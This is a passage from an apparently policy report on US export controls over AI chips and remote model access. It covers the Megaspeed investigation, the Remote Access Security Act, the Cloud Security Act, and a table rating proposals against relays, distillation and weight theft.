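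An investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, shows how slow checks can be. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for suspected export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Under the new rule, Nvidia would have to ask about Megaspeed's customers before a sale instead of handing over records afterwards.

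To reduce the risk of smuggling, BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with a US headquarters or parent. A Malaysian university that has never dealt with China may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American company in Malaysia does not need. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

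### The bill to control remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about BIS's authority. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator Dave McCormick's office announced a Senate version, which also has sponsors from both parties. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. If it does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

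Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The bill would not itself ban anything, and BIS would decide which items, countries and uses to cover. This would let the government respond quickly to new kinds of access, but companies can't tell from the bill what they would have to do.

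It is also uncertain whether the bill would cover the use of Claude. CNAS thinks the bill would let BIS regulate access to models through an API. Anthropic's servers contain controlled chips, and a user in Shanghai who sends a prompt makes those chips run. But unlike a company that rents the machine, the user cannot choose what program the chips run. A court might therefore distinguish between using a chip remotely and buying an answer that a chip helped to produce. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but criticises the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly.

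If the bill did cover models, the government would have a clearer legal basis for an order like the one against Claude Fable 5. That basis would help the government enforce a narrow refusal, for example against a relay operator who had moved to a new provider. It would also make a sudden worldwide restriction easier to defend in court.

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced it in June. Voluntary reports cost less than checking every customer, and a company could file one when it noticed something strange but could not prove a violation. But a company could also choose not to report a suspicious customer it profits from.

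### What each proposal could prevent

None of these measures can take back copied weights or outputs, though controls on chips can make them harder to use. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each measure is meant to work, because no one has published a test of any of them against relays or distillers.

| Proposal | Refused user poses as an accepted one | Accepted user passes access on | Rival distils the model | Weights leave the provider |
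|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warning signs | Helps if a banned user reuses a card, address or prompt | Helps connect accounts from the same pool | Helps most when a campaign uses several providers | No help |
| Pseudonyms, records and audits | Helps only if the intermediary checks its users | Works with honest intermediaries, but relays can invent codes | Lets a provider stop one collector without closing a whole product | No help |
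| Penalties for foreign intermediaries | May deter merchants who sell false accounts | Can hurt large, identifiable relays | Raises the cost for developers that want to sell or raise money abroad | Little help |
| BIS's checks on rented chips | No direct help | No direct help, but a model for checking customers' customers | Makes training a copy harder, except on chips in China or the United States | Makes running a large model at scale harder |
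| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on the rules BIS writes | Could support action against relays if it covers models | Could cover both collecting answers and renting chips | Could restrict the rented chips needed to run the model |
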